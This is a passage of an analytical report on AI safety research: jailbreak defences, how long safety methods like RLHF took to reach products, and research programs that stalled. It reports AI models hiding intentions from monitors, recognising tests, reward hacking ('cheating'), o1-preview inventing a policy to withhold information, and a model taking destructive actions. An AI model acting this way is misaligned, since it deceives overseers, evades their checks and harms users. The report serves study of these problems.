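A serious weakness here means an attack that, on more than five of the eight questions, got at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The clearest improvement is the fall in cost, with Anthropic estimating that the final version adds about 1% to the cost of running a model. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that figure is measured from the 0.38 points in 2025. Compared with the first-generation system in the table, refusals fell by about a third.

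The improvement in protection is less certain. At the first generation's rate, testers would have found about four serious weaknesses in the final version instead of one, and such small numbers can easily differ by chance. The tests also used different questions and rewards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the official tests of the two-stage version without a probe, but experts working outside the bounty program did, with considerable effort and automated tools. No tester had reported one for the final version as of January 2026, but this may prove little, because the official tests of the earlier version had also found none.

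A successful jailbreak may still leave the attacker with a less capable model. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but only 49% with one method of disguising requests and answers and 32.3% with another. The difference is worrying because attackers may find other methods that weaken the model less.

### How far the comparison goes

Work on image robustness can help forecast progress on other safety problems that involve an adversary. Defenders have to handle every possible input because an attacker needs only one that works, and attackers can study each new defence. Thirteen years of research have not secured classifiers of even small images, so a quick solution for chatbots that accept any text seems unlikely.

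But a chatbot company may not need a complete solution. The image benchmark assumes an attacker with full access to the model and unlimited attempts. A company that runs its own chatbot can keep the model private, watch for repeated attempts, block accounts and update its defences after an attack. It can also check for misuse across multiple conversations. In November 2026, Anthropic began a public trial of a system meant to detect misuse spread across many requests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Such a system could help against people who split a harmful project into questions that each look innocent.

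Rando and colleagues accept that layered protections have helped users, but warn that complicated and secret systems are difficult for outsiders to test. They also distinguish average from worst-case security. Newer models may be harder to attack on average, but most could still produce harmful answers under attack, and a rare successful attack becomes more serious as models become more capable.

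Layered protections are most convincing where an attacker needs many successes and the developer controls the model. They are much weaker where one success could cause a disaster, and they offer little protection once a company has published a model's weights, because anyone running the model can leave out the classifiers. The history of image robustness is a good guide to how long it may take to guarantee a model's behaviour under attack, but not to how quickly a company can make attacks more difficult, since Anthropic cut the cost of its classifiers by over 96% in about a year.

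Rando and colleagues find most of the difficulties of adversarial robustness in prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads), training data poisoning, and unlearning, which must withstand attempts to recover the deleted knowledge. Scalable oversight resembles robustness whenever developers train a model against a judge, because training rewards the model for finding the judge's mistakes. Dangerous-capability evaluation resembles it only if a model deliberately hides what it can do. Most mechanistic interpretability has no adversary, since a model such as GPT-2 does not change its circuits in response to being studied.

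Detecting misuse from a model's internal activations is harder to classify. Anthropic considers the activations much more difficult to manipulate than the model's answers, and its probe catches some attacks that the separate classifier misses. But researchers used similar methods to detect adversarial images, and newer attacks defeated those detectors.

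## How long safety methods took to reach products

One way to measure uptake is the time between a method's first paper and its first use in a product. For well-known safety methods, this lag ranges from zero to more than eight years, with at least one method still not used in a product.

### Choosing the dates

How long a method took to reach products depends heavily on which dates one picks. This section measures from the first paper that tried the method on a neural network until a frontier developer's own documents show that the company used it to train, test or run a model available to customers. Experiments on research models don't count as the endpoint.

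Secrecy can bias measured lags in either direction. If a company uses a method for years without mentioning it, the lag looks too long, or the method looks unused. If a company invents a method and holds back the paper until the product is ready, the lag looks too short. Measured lags for recent methods also skew short, because a method from 2024 that takes five years to reach a product won't have a lag to count until 2029.

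### RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback took about five years. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula, such as a good backflip. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The system acts in a video game or a simulated robot body, and software selects pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long.
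2. A person picks the better clip in each pair.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices.
4. The system learns to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly.

If R(A) and R(B) are the reward model's total scores for two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip A is

P(A) = e^R(A) ÷ (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the choices people made.

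The reward model saves a lot of human time because people judge less than 1% of what the system does. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and most tasks needed 30 minutes to five hours of their time in total. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that another group had used much the same approach in 2012, on far simpler tasks and with hand-written features. Measuring from 2012 would roughly double the lag.

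Researchers then moved the method to language. A team led by Daniel Ziegler used it in 2019 to make a language model continue text in a chosen style and write summaries, and a team led by Nisan Stiennon worked further on summaries in 2020. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to the whole range of requests that OpenAI's customers were making. Their starting point was GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of internet text and often did not do what users asked. They turned it into InstructGPT in three steps:

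1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model practised on about 31,000 prompts and learned to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the answers of a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Contractors who had supplied training data for InstructGPT and those who had not showed about the same preference.

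It is hard to say when RLHF reached customers. OpenAI had offered an early version of InstructGPT since January 2021, but had trained it only on written examples. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that InstructGPT was now the default for customers who built on its models. OpenAI called this the first time its alignment research had reached a product, but said in a footnote that the models on sale used a "slightly different training method" from the one in the paper.

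According to *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* from Scale, which supplied some of OpenAI's contractors, a later model, davinci-002, still learned by imitating human examples and highly rated answers, while its successor, davinci-003, was trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. OpenAI released davinci-003 in November 2022, the same month as ChatGPT, which also used RLHF. The lag is therefore 4 years and 7 months by OpenAI's own description, or 5 years and 5 months if only the full method counts.

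### Two methods invented by their users

Constitutional AI probably took about three months to reach a product. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to replace human judgements of harmful answers with a model's judgements, guided by a short list of written principles. In the first of two training stages, a model trained only to be helpful answered a harmful request, criticised its own answer according to one of the principles, and rewrote it. In one example, the model recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, noted that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and advised against it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers.

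In the second stage, the model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and another model chose the one that better fitted a principle. A reward model learned from these choices, and the rest of the process was like RLHF. People still judged which answers were helpful.

Anthropic released its chatbot, Claude, on 14 March 2023, after a few months of private trials. *Introducing Claude* (2023) does not mention the method, but The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI* reported that the company had used it. In 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it began training Claude models with the method in 2023. Anthropic's own documents therefore imply a lag of about a year or less.

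Deliberative alignment was in a product before OpenAI had published a paper on it. The method is for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Constitutional AI uses its principles to choose training examples, but the model doesn't study the principles themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how to teach a model the text of the rules:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety examples.
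2. Add the relevant safety rules to each prompt, and collect answers whose reasoning refers to the rules.
3. Remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on what remains, so that it has to recall them.
4. Improve its reasoning by reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the rules.

OpenAI announced deliberative alignment on 20 December 2024, but had already described its use in the o1 models' system card, a report on their safety tests, on 5 December (OpenAI, 2024). On a difficult set of harmful requests, o1 avoided unsafe answers 92% of the time, compared with 71% for the older GPT-4o. The two models differed in many other ways, so deliberative alignment may not account for the whole improvement.

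In a later test on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, the method reduced signs of covert misbehaviour about 30-fold. But ARI's *AI Safety Research Highlights of 2025* notes that the models sometimes recognised the tests, which could explain part of the improvement.

### Interpretability and written reasoning in safety tests

Anthropic first used tools from mechanistic interpretability in its pre-release tests in September 2025, according to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers looked for internal signs that the model recognised a test, then suppressed those signs to see whether its behaviour changed. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model's representations of ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training.

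The start date is less clear. The lag is two years if counted from *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the first papers to extract features from language models with autoencoders, and five and a half years if counted from the image-model circuits in *Zoom In*. Anthropic has continued the practice. In June 2026 it reported that its new model, Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a task, and that the model's internal activity indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive.

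Monitoring written reasoning is easier than interpretability because the reasoning is already in words. For the o1 system card, OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for deception in o1-preview's reasoning and answers to about 100,000 artificial prompts. GPT-4o flagged 0.17% of the responses. In about half of those, o1-preview had invented a company policy and withheld information because of it. GPT-4o had been 92% accurate on a small set of known examples, but that doesn't show how many deceptive responses it missed among the 100,000.

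This was a trial on artificial prompts, so it barely counts as use. Bai and colleagues had suggested two years earlier that written reasoning could make a model's decisions easier to inspect, but they did not build a monitor. An OpenAI study that ARI summarises found an unusual weakness in monitoring: training a model to satisfy the monitor can teach it to hide its intentions. Developers may therefore have to leave some bad reasoning uncorrected even when they find it.

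### The lags compared

The table also includes three methods of scalable oversight: critic models, debate and iterated amplification.

| Method | Clock starts | First documented use | Lag | With other dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017 | January 2022 | 4 years 7 months | 5 years 5 months for the full method; about 10 years from the 2012 work |
| Critic models | 2022 | June 2024 | About 2 years | About 3 years to routine code review |
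| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | 2023, probably March | Probably 3 months | At most about a year |
| Interpretability in pre-release tests | September 2023 | September 2025 | 2 years | 5½ years from *Zoom In* |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | December 2024 | None | Use documented 15 days before the announcement |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | December 2024 | December 2024 (trial) | None | 2 years from the suggestion by Bai and colleagues |
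| Debate | May 2018 | None | More than 8 years so far | – |
| Iterated amplification | October 2018 | None | About 8 years so far | – |

An average of the six completed lags would be misleading, since it would leave out the two methods that have waited longest.

### Why some methods were faster

Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment came from the companies that used them. Their inventors could work on production models, and each company could adopt its method before anyone outside had heard of it. But working at a developer does not guarantee that a method will be adopted. OpenAI researchers helped invent RLHF, debate and amplification, and only RLHF has reached a product.

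A benefit to customers seems to matter more. People preferred a small model trained with RLHF to one over 100 times its size. Anthropic's previous assistant often avoided difficult questions, partly because contractors had rewarded evasive answers. Constitutional AI reduced this problem, and Anthropic (2023) advertised the method as making models more helpful and more harmless than standard RLHF did. Debate has no comparable selling point, at least on the questions customers usually ask.

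A method's computing needs and its effect on a model's performance also influence how soon it reaches products. Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. At first, RLHF also made the model worse at some standard language tasks, a loss that researchers call an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues removed most of this loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data, and warned that developers might not adopt a method with a high alignment tax. Interpretability tests don't slow down a product, because researchers run them before release. Debate would require more computing for every answer used in training.

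Legal requirements explain little about how long these methods took to reach products, because no law required any of the methods in the table when developers first used them. Some laws now require capability tests, but developers began running them voluntarily.

RLHF also took longer to reach products because there was no suitable product at first. In 2017 it worked on video games and simulated robots, and OpenAI did not sell access to a language model until 2020. InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, became OpenAI's default model less than two years later. Constitutional AI was published when Anthropic was about to launch a chatbot, and it could reuse most of the RLHF training process. These circumstances probably explain much of the difference between RLHF's five-year lag and Constitutional AI's three-month lag. Later lags may therefore be short partly because the slow development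 work had already been done for RLHF.

Eight methods are too few to reliably separate the effects of at least five possible causes. But every method that developers adopted for training either improved the product or made human feedback cheaper or more accurate. Interpretability is the table's best example of a method adopted mainly for safety, and all its documented use is at one company.

### The 17-year lag in medicine

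Medical researchers often repeat that new findings take 17 years to reach patients. That figure is very weak, so it is a poor basis for calling five years fast. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers and found that they had measured different parts of the process.

Three of the estimates agreed on 17 years largely by coincidence. The first came from adding together separate studies of different stages. One of those stages had taken anywhere from 6 to 13 years, and allowing for this range changed the total to 17 to 23 years. The second measured how long four generations of papers on newborn care took to build on one another. The third covered drugs from discovery to sale, and 17 was the top of its range of 10 to 17 years. Only one of the 23 papers, the one that added the stages together, followed research all the way into medical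 practice.

A more useful comparison is the time from the start of clinical testing to US marketing approval, which averaged 8.2 years in one of the review's studies and 7.5 in another. RLHF took about three years from its first language experiments to ChatGPT. Part of the difference is that drug companies spend much of their time in testing showing that a drug is safe and works, while OpenAI did not have to show a regulator that RLHF made its models safer.

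Medical lags can also shrink in an emergency. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examined how a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. Fast adoption is not always good, though. Morris and colleagues mention that doctors widely used the drug lidocaine preventively in heart-attack care for 25 years with no evidence that it worked.

### Was RLHF a safety success?

Companies may have adopted RLHF because it made chatbots easier to sell, in which case its lag is a poor measure of how quickly safety methods reach products. The InstructGPT results give some support to this view. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but no fewer without that instruction, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic. It was also no less biased, and OpenAI warned that a model that follows instructions better may be easier to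 misuse.

Defenders of RLHF can reply that it was meant to solve the safety problem of getting a system to do what people want. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues presented their work as a step towards preventing AI systems from pursuing the wrong objectives, and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment later used the same techniques to teach models which requests to refuse.

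The reply justifies counting RLHF as real uptake of safety research. But RLHF's adoption is not a good guide to how quickly developers would adopt a method that makes a model safer but slower, more expensive or less pleasant to use. RLHF can also reward the wrong behavior. OpenAI's o1 system card warned that training a model to satisfy users could make its answers overly agreeable or inaccurate, and a company that measures success by user satisfaction could easily mistake that for an improvement.

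## Research programs that stalled, closed or changed direction

Since 2016, safety research has often failed to reach a product because the people doing it gave up, lost their jobs or moved to other problems. If researchers keep abandoning programs before anyone can build on them, the field could gain people and papers for years without maturing.

### The five problems of 2016

*Whose Safety?* sorts safety papers into 19 subdomains adapted from published research agendas. Scalable oversight is the only one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that still has its own subdomain.

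The main idea for preventing side effects was to penalise a robot for changing its surroundings. In simple form,

total reward = task reward − λ × d(s, b)

Here s is the state of the environment, b is a baseline state, d measures the distance between them, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Amodei and colleagues saw that the baseline would be hard to choose. If b is the starting state, the robot has a reason to resist every change, including changes that people make. If b is the state that would have resulted had the robot stopped moving, the baseline for a robot carrying a heavy box may be one in which it dropped the box. Distance is also hard to define, because a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how the designer describes the environment.

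*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) supplied small simulated worlds for testing all of the five problems except scalable oversight. Two standard learning algorithms became good at collecting the visible reward but failed the tests for side effects and reward hacking, as expected, since neither had any mechanism for handling them. Researchers then proposed better penalties for side effects. The method in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), for example, rewards an agent for leaving other tasks possible. Three months later, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) reviewed the remaining difficulties.

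This literature seems to have thinned out soon afterwards, probably because its methods suited agents in small simulated worlds. A coding agent acts on files, websites and people, and nobody can list all the states these could be in. The danger has become more real, as Mythos 5's destructive actions showed, but developers now test for such behaviour more than they try to define a general penalty for it.

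Researchers have also called reward hacking "reward gaming" and "specification gaming", and AISI called it "cheating" in its tests of frontier models. The main example in 2016 was imaginary, but every model in those tests cheated.

Safe exploration and distributional shift already had large literatures in 2016, and work on them continued within those literatures. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that safe reinforcement learning formed a distinct cluster in the papers they reviewed, with close ties to control engineering. More of those papers dealt with unsafe exploration than with adversarial attacks. Their search ended in November 2023, so it doesn't cover later work. *Whose Safety?* classifies most research of this kind as reliability or general machine learning, so its absence from the safety count doesn't mean that researchers stopped doing it.

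| Problem | What happened | Where the work is now |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Faded as a separate literature after about 2021 | Tests for destructive actions by AI agents |
| Reward hacking | Continued under several names | Training and testing of language models |
| Scalable oversight | Kept its name but moved to harder cases | 113 papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
| Safe exploration | Continued, mostly outside narrow AI safety | Safe reinforcement learning and control engineering |
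| Distributional shift | Continued, mostly outside narrow AI safety | Research on reliability and generalisation |

Nobody has solved any of the five or shown that any of them was a mistake. Someone who searched for the original names would greatly overestimate how much researchers have abandoned.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) abandoned research. It has changed direction about five times, according to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* by its chief executive, Malo Bourgon. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would mean greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such AI safe. From about 2006 to 2012, it built communities interested in existential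 risk.

From 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked mainly on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents. The usual model puts a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment, with a stable channel connecting them, but a real AI system is part of the world it reasons about. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" therefore treat the boundary as something to derive instead of assuming it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's "infra-Bayesianism" deals with an agent whose hypotheses may not include the truth.

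In 2017 MIRI began a more ambitious program to find a way to build AI without gradient descent, the process that trains neural networks. Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. MIRI had enough money, with about $6.4 million in donations that year, and decided not to hold its usual winter fundraiser.

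Soares stopped partly because progress was too slow. If AI safety has a deadline, a program that advances too slowly is worth dropping even if its ideas are sound. According to MIRI (2024), it cut back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and began moving towards policy and public communication in 2023. By then its leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that they had also gained some hope of an international agreement to halt AI development, because politicians and the public had taken the risk more seriously than MIRI's leaders expected.

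Bourgon's update includes a dissent from a colleague who thought research was still MIRI's greater advantage beyond the short term. The colleague wanted technical work on safety standards and expected it to persuade regulators and AI companies better than philosophical arguments would.

The Agent Foundations team left MIRI in mid-2024. MIRI had considered keeping the team as an independent group with separate funding, but decided to split from it completely. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, abramdemski (2024), one of the team's researchers, described being out of work for more than a month, after losing much of the year's research time to the decision and to job applications.

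MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced a daily news service about AI and listed recent campaigning for a global halt. It also mentioned six new papers on technical governance, so MIRI still does research, though mostly of a different kind. Duleba, who used to work at MIRI, writes in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that technical alignment work there never stopped entirely but is much smaller than it was.

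MIRI's leaders judged the 2017 program a failure on its merits, but they objected to agent foundations because they doubted it would produce significant results in time. Someone who expects advanced AI to take 50 years could accept everything they said about agent foundations and still fund it.

### The decline of agent foundations

Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, according to *Whose Safety?*. The size of the drop is uncertain because the 2020 figure comes from only 34 safety papers, about six of them on agent foundations. If the classifier had put three of those six in another safety category, the 2020 share would have been half as large. *Whose Safety?* marks shares from years with fewer than 50 papers as unstable.

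By 2025 the topic accounted for about eight of 1,282, and keeping its share would have required about 226. Its total for all six years was 37.

Figures based on conference papers also leave out most of what MIRI's researchers wrote. Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism both appeared in long series of online posts. The figures are good evidence that agent foundations never entered mainstream machine learning, but much weaker evidence of how many people worked on it.

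### OpenAI's safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* reported that the team aimed to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years, partly by building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

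Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months into its four-year plan. Leike complained that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never allocated the promised share of computing power. Ten months was too short to judge the plan, so the closure is weak evidence about whether the research would have worked.

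OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since. It broke up its Mission Alignment team of six or seven people, and the team's former head, Josh Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist" (*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president in July 2026, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving.

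A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In October the company defended firing several safety researchers over an alleged "breach of trust". The researchers said their dismissal would make others afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

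A merger can bring safety researchers closer to the people who train the models, or leave them with less power to object. An organisation chart doesn't show which has happened. But frequent reorganisation harms long-term research either way, because a four-year plan needs a team that lasts that long.

### Ought and the Future of Humanity Institute

Iterated amplification assumes that people can solve a hard problem by splitting it into small pieces, each handled by someone who sees only that piece. Ought, a non-profit in San Francisco, called this "factored cognition" and tested it. In one experiment, programmers worked on a problem in short turns, and each had to continue from the previous person's notes.

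When language models improved, Ought gave them the small pieces instead. It broke questions about scientific papers into steps, looked for the steps where the model went wrong, and rewrote those. On one task, describing the placebo used in a medical trial, this raised accuracy from 25% to 65%. Ought's main project became Elicit, an assistant for searching and summarising research. Ought spun Elicit off as a company in 2023.

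Ought does not seem to have settled its original question. Its results suggest that splitting up a task helps when a person can inspect the steps, but they do not show that it would work for problems too hard for anyone to check, which the research was meant to address.

The Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, closed on 16 April 2024 for reasons that had little to do with its results. By the institute's own account, the university's Faculty of Philosophy barred it from hiring or raising money starting in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Oxford may have had reasons that the institute's account leaves out, but because of the fundraising ban, the closure does not show that donors were unwilling to support the institute.

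| Program | End or change | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 program | 2020 | Its leaders lost faith in the approach |
| MIRI's Agent Foundations team | 2024 | Its leaders thought results would come too late |
| Superalignment | 2024 | Its heads left, after complaints about company support |
| Ought's factored cognition | By 2023 | Language models replaced people, and a product took over |
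| Future of Humanity Institute | 2024 | Conflict with its host university |

Only the 2017 program is a clear intellectual failure by its own researchers' judgement.

### Two ways to read the turnover

A pessimist can argue that results do not accumulate, because each group starts with its own vocabulary and tools, works for a few years and disperses, and its successors start again. The gridworlds of 2017 are little help in testing chatbots, and the interpretability researchers who moved from studying neurons to studying autoencoder features have partly moved back.

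An optimist can reply that AI systems change quickly and the field that studies them should too. Working on penalties designed for simulated robots would be a poor use of effort now, and when time is short, it is better to drop a weak idea than to persist with it. Soares made much the same case for ending the 2017 program.

Turnover is also common elsewhere in AI. *Paper Espresso* (2026) tracked the monthly share of papers on different AI topics and found that topics gained share gradually, then typically lost half of it within a month of the peak. The drop looks so fast partly because monthly shares are noisy. A topic's peak is often a month that was high by chance, so the next month is usually lower. Some topics with falling shares, including large language models, still had rising numbers of papers, as agent foundations did. But the general pattern makes it hard to treat changing fashions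 as a special weakness of safety research.

If results do not accumulate, we would expect later researchers to make little use of an abandoned program's concepts, tools or people. If researchers are instead dropping only the weak parts, the good parts should appear in other work.

Much of the Superalignment team's work remained useful after OpenAI's support for the team failed, more so than the work of the other programs in this section. Other researchers took up its question of how much a strong model can learn from a weak supervisor. Soon after the team ended, OpenAI began using models like CriticGPT, which Jan Leike had worked on. Leike moved to Anthropic and continued similar research there.

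Ought's methods survive in Elicit, which uses them mainly to answer questions about research papers rather than to supervise superhuman systems. The Future of Humanity Institute's AI governance group survived the institute's closure because it had become an independent organisation, GovAI, in 2021.

The evidence on agent foundations is mixed. An employee commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* called the team a "slam dunk" at the time and thought many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. That is a colleague's opinion, and 37 conference papers in six years don't suggest wide use. Some of the people continued the work. ALTER, an Israeli non-profit, reported in 2024 that its American sister project had hired Appel to continue mathematical safety research as MIRI withdrew from it.

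MIRI's 2017 program does worst because most of its work was secret by default, so outsiders could not reuse it even if parts were good. Its staff moved to other programs more easily than its results did. Buck Shlegeris, who worked at MIRI until about 2020, went on to lead Redwood Research, which developed much of the early work on AI control. Evan Hubinger moved from MIRI to Anthropic and studied deceptive models there. Staff moves are the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, however, because researchers who change employers may leave their old ideas behind.

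Neither argument fits these cases well. Later researchers reused too much of the work for the pessimist to be right. The optimist assumes that weak ideas are the ones that disappear, but at least two of the five programs ended because of disputes with their host institutions, which can happen to good research too. Published work usually remained useful after its program ended, so secrecy probably did more than turnover to stop results from accumulating.

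### What gene therapy did differently

Gene therapy changed direction after much worse setbacks. American doctors began the first approved trial in 1990, on a four-year-old girl with a severe immune deficiency. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania after an immune reaction to the adenovirus that carried the new gene. A few years later, several children in a French trial developed leukaemia because a different virus had inserted the new gene near genes that can cause cancer.

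Many companies and investors left the field. The researchers who stayed pursued the same goal with different carriers. James Wilson, whose institute had run the Pennsylvania trial, turned to adeno-associated viruses, which provoke weaker immune reactions. His laboratory found several useful new ones, including the virus that carries the gene in a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy. US regulators approved that treatment in 2019, twenty years after Gelsinger's death.

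A field can therefore abandon its main method, lose much of its support and still mature. Gene therapists had advantages over AI safety researchers, though. They could see whether a patient had improved, and later researchers knew what to change because investigators had worked out in some detail why the early treatments caused harm. When MIRI announced the departure of its Agent Foundations team, the first request in the comments was for a post-mortem of the team's work.

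## Textbooks, courses, venues and what machine learning supplied

Courses, textbooks, conferences and journals can keep a research team's work in use after the team closes. AI safety has acquired most of these since 2019, at about the pace of other young fields. It got a great deal of help from machine learning, which already had the researchers, reviewers, software and money that most young fields lack.

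### From a reading group to a journal

AI safety had a regular workshop by January 2019, when SafeAI met in Honolulu during AAAI, a large AI conference. *SafeAI 2019*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reports that researchers presented 22 papers and that the organisers wanted to embed safety in the wider field. Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues edited the *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019). One editor worked for the arms maker Lockheed Martin, so the workshop covered AI safety in its broad sense. A similar workshop met in Macao that August.

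The first widely used AI safety course began in 2021. Before then, newcomers in Cambridge could join a discussion group that read one paper at a time, but many lacked the background to follow the discussion and didn't come back. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, drew up a curriculum, and ten leaders of local groups tried it out early that year. One organiser expected about 50 applications for the summer round, but more than 250 people applied. The organisers accepted 168, who read for about two hours a week and discussed the readings in groups of about five. Around 120 attended at least three-quarters of the discussions.

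The project became BlueDot Impact, which says its first AI safety course was in 2022 and had 400 participants. In their review of that course, the organisers reported only 342 offers. BlueDot also reports training 900 people in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and over 10,000 in 2026, but doesn't say whether these are yearly or running totals. Its courses also cover biosecurity, so the figures probably include people who were not studying AI safety.

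The first textbook, Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, appeared in 2024. *CAIS Field Building*, from the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit Hendrycks runs, describes the book as a non-technical introduction. Students can learn from it why people worry about AI, but would need other material to learn how to do the research. Hendrycks had already made a technical course with lectures and assignments in 2022.

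Dedicated conferences began in 2024 with the Technical AI Safety Conference in Tokyo. Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *Open calls for papers* lists the May 2026 meeting in Oxford as the third. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held a broader conference in Paris in February 2025 and another a year later. OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton among the Paris speakers. There are also regular discussion meetings, including a series for which *London Alignment Workshop* names five host cities before London and which met in Seoul in July 2026.

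*The Alignment Journal* came last, announcing on 22 October 2026 that it was open for submissions (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). It has since listed four papers as under review and none as published.

### Three earlier fields

Public cryptography, conservation biology and quantum computing all have fairly well-documented beginnings.

Until the 1970s, governments did most research on codes in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. The first CRYPTO conference followed in 1981, Dorothy Denning's textbook *Cryptography and Data Security* in 1982 and the *Journal of Cryptology* in 1988. *Cryptologia* had started in 1977, but it mostly covered the history of codes and older ciphers.

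Conservation biology took its name from a 1978 conference in San Diego. The Society for Conservation Biology began holding annual meetings and publishing a journal in 1987, and Richard Primack's textbook appeared in 1993.

Quantum computing can be dated from Richard Feynman's 1982 paper or from Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm, which brought many more people into the field. John Preskill began teaching an influential course at Caltech in 1997, and the main annual meeting, QIP, began in 1998. Michael Nielsen and Isaac Chuang's textbook followed in 2000, and a specialist journal in 2001.

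The table gives the number of years from each starting point to each milestone. A dash means that there is no well-documented date.

| Field and starting date | Regular workshop | Widely used course | Textbook | Own conference | Research journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cryptography, 1976 | 5 | – | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Conservation biology, 1978 | – | – | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| Quantum computing, 1982 | 16 | 15 | 18 | 16 | 19 |
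| Quantum computing, 1994 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| AI safety, 2000 | 19 | 21 | 24 | 24 | 26 |
| AI safety, 2014 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| AI safety, 2016 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

CRYPTO and QIP both began as workshops and grew into conferences, so each counts in both columns. The journal figures for AI safety measure the time until submissions opened, while those for the other fields measure the time until a first issue, so AI safety appears slightly faster by comparison.

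If we count from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, AI safety took longer than cryptography to get a textbook and a conference, and about as long as conservation biology to get a conference and a journal. Counting from 2014, when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience, adds two years to each figure but changes the comparisons little. Counting from 2000, when the organisation that became MIRI was founded, makes AI safety slower than all three comparison fields, but that date is hard to defend because the organisation turned to safety only around 2003.

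Counting from 2016 makes AI safety seem to have matured faster than it did, just as counting from 1994 does for quantum computing, because both dates leave out years of slow early work. Counting from those dates, quantum computing reached every milestone in less time than AI safety did, except the regular workshop.

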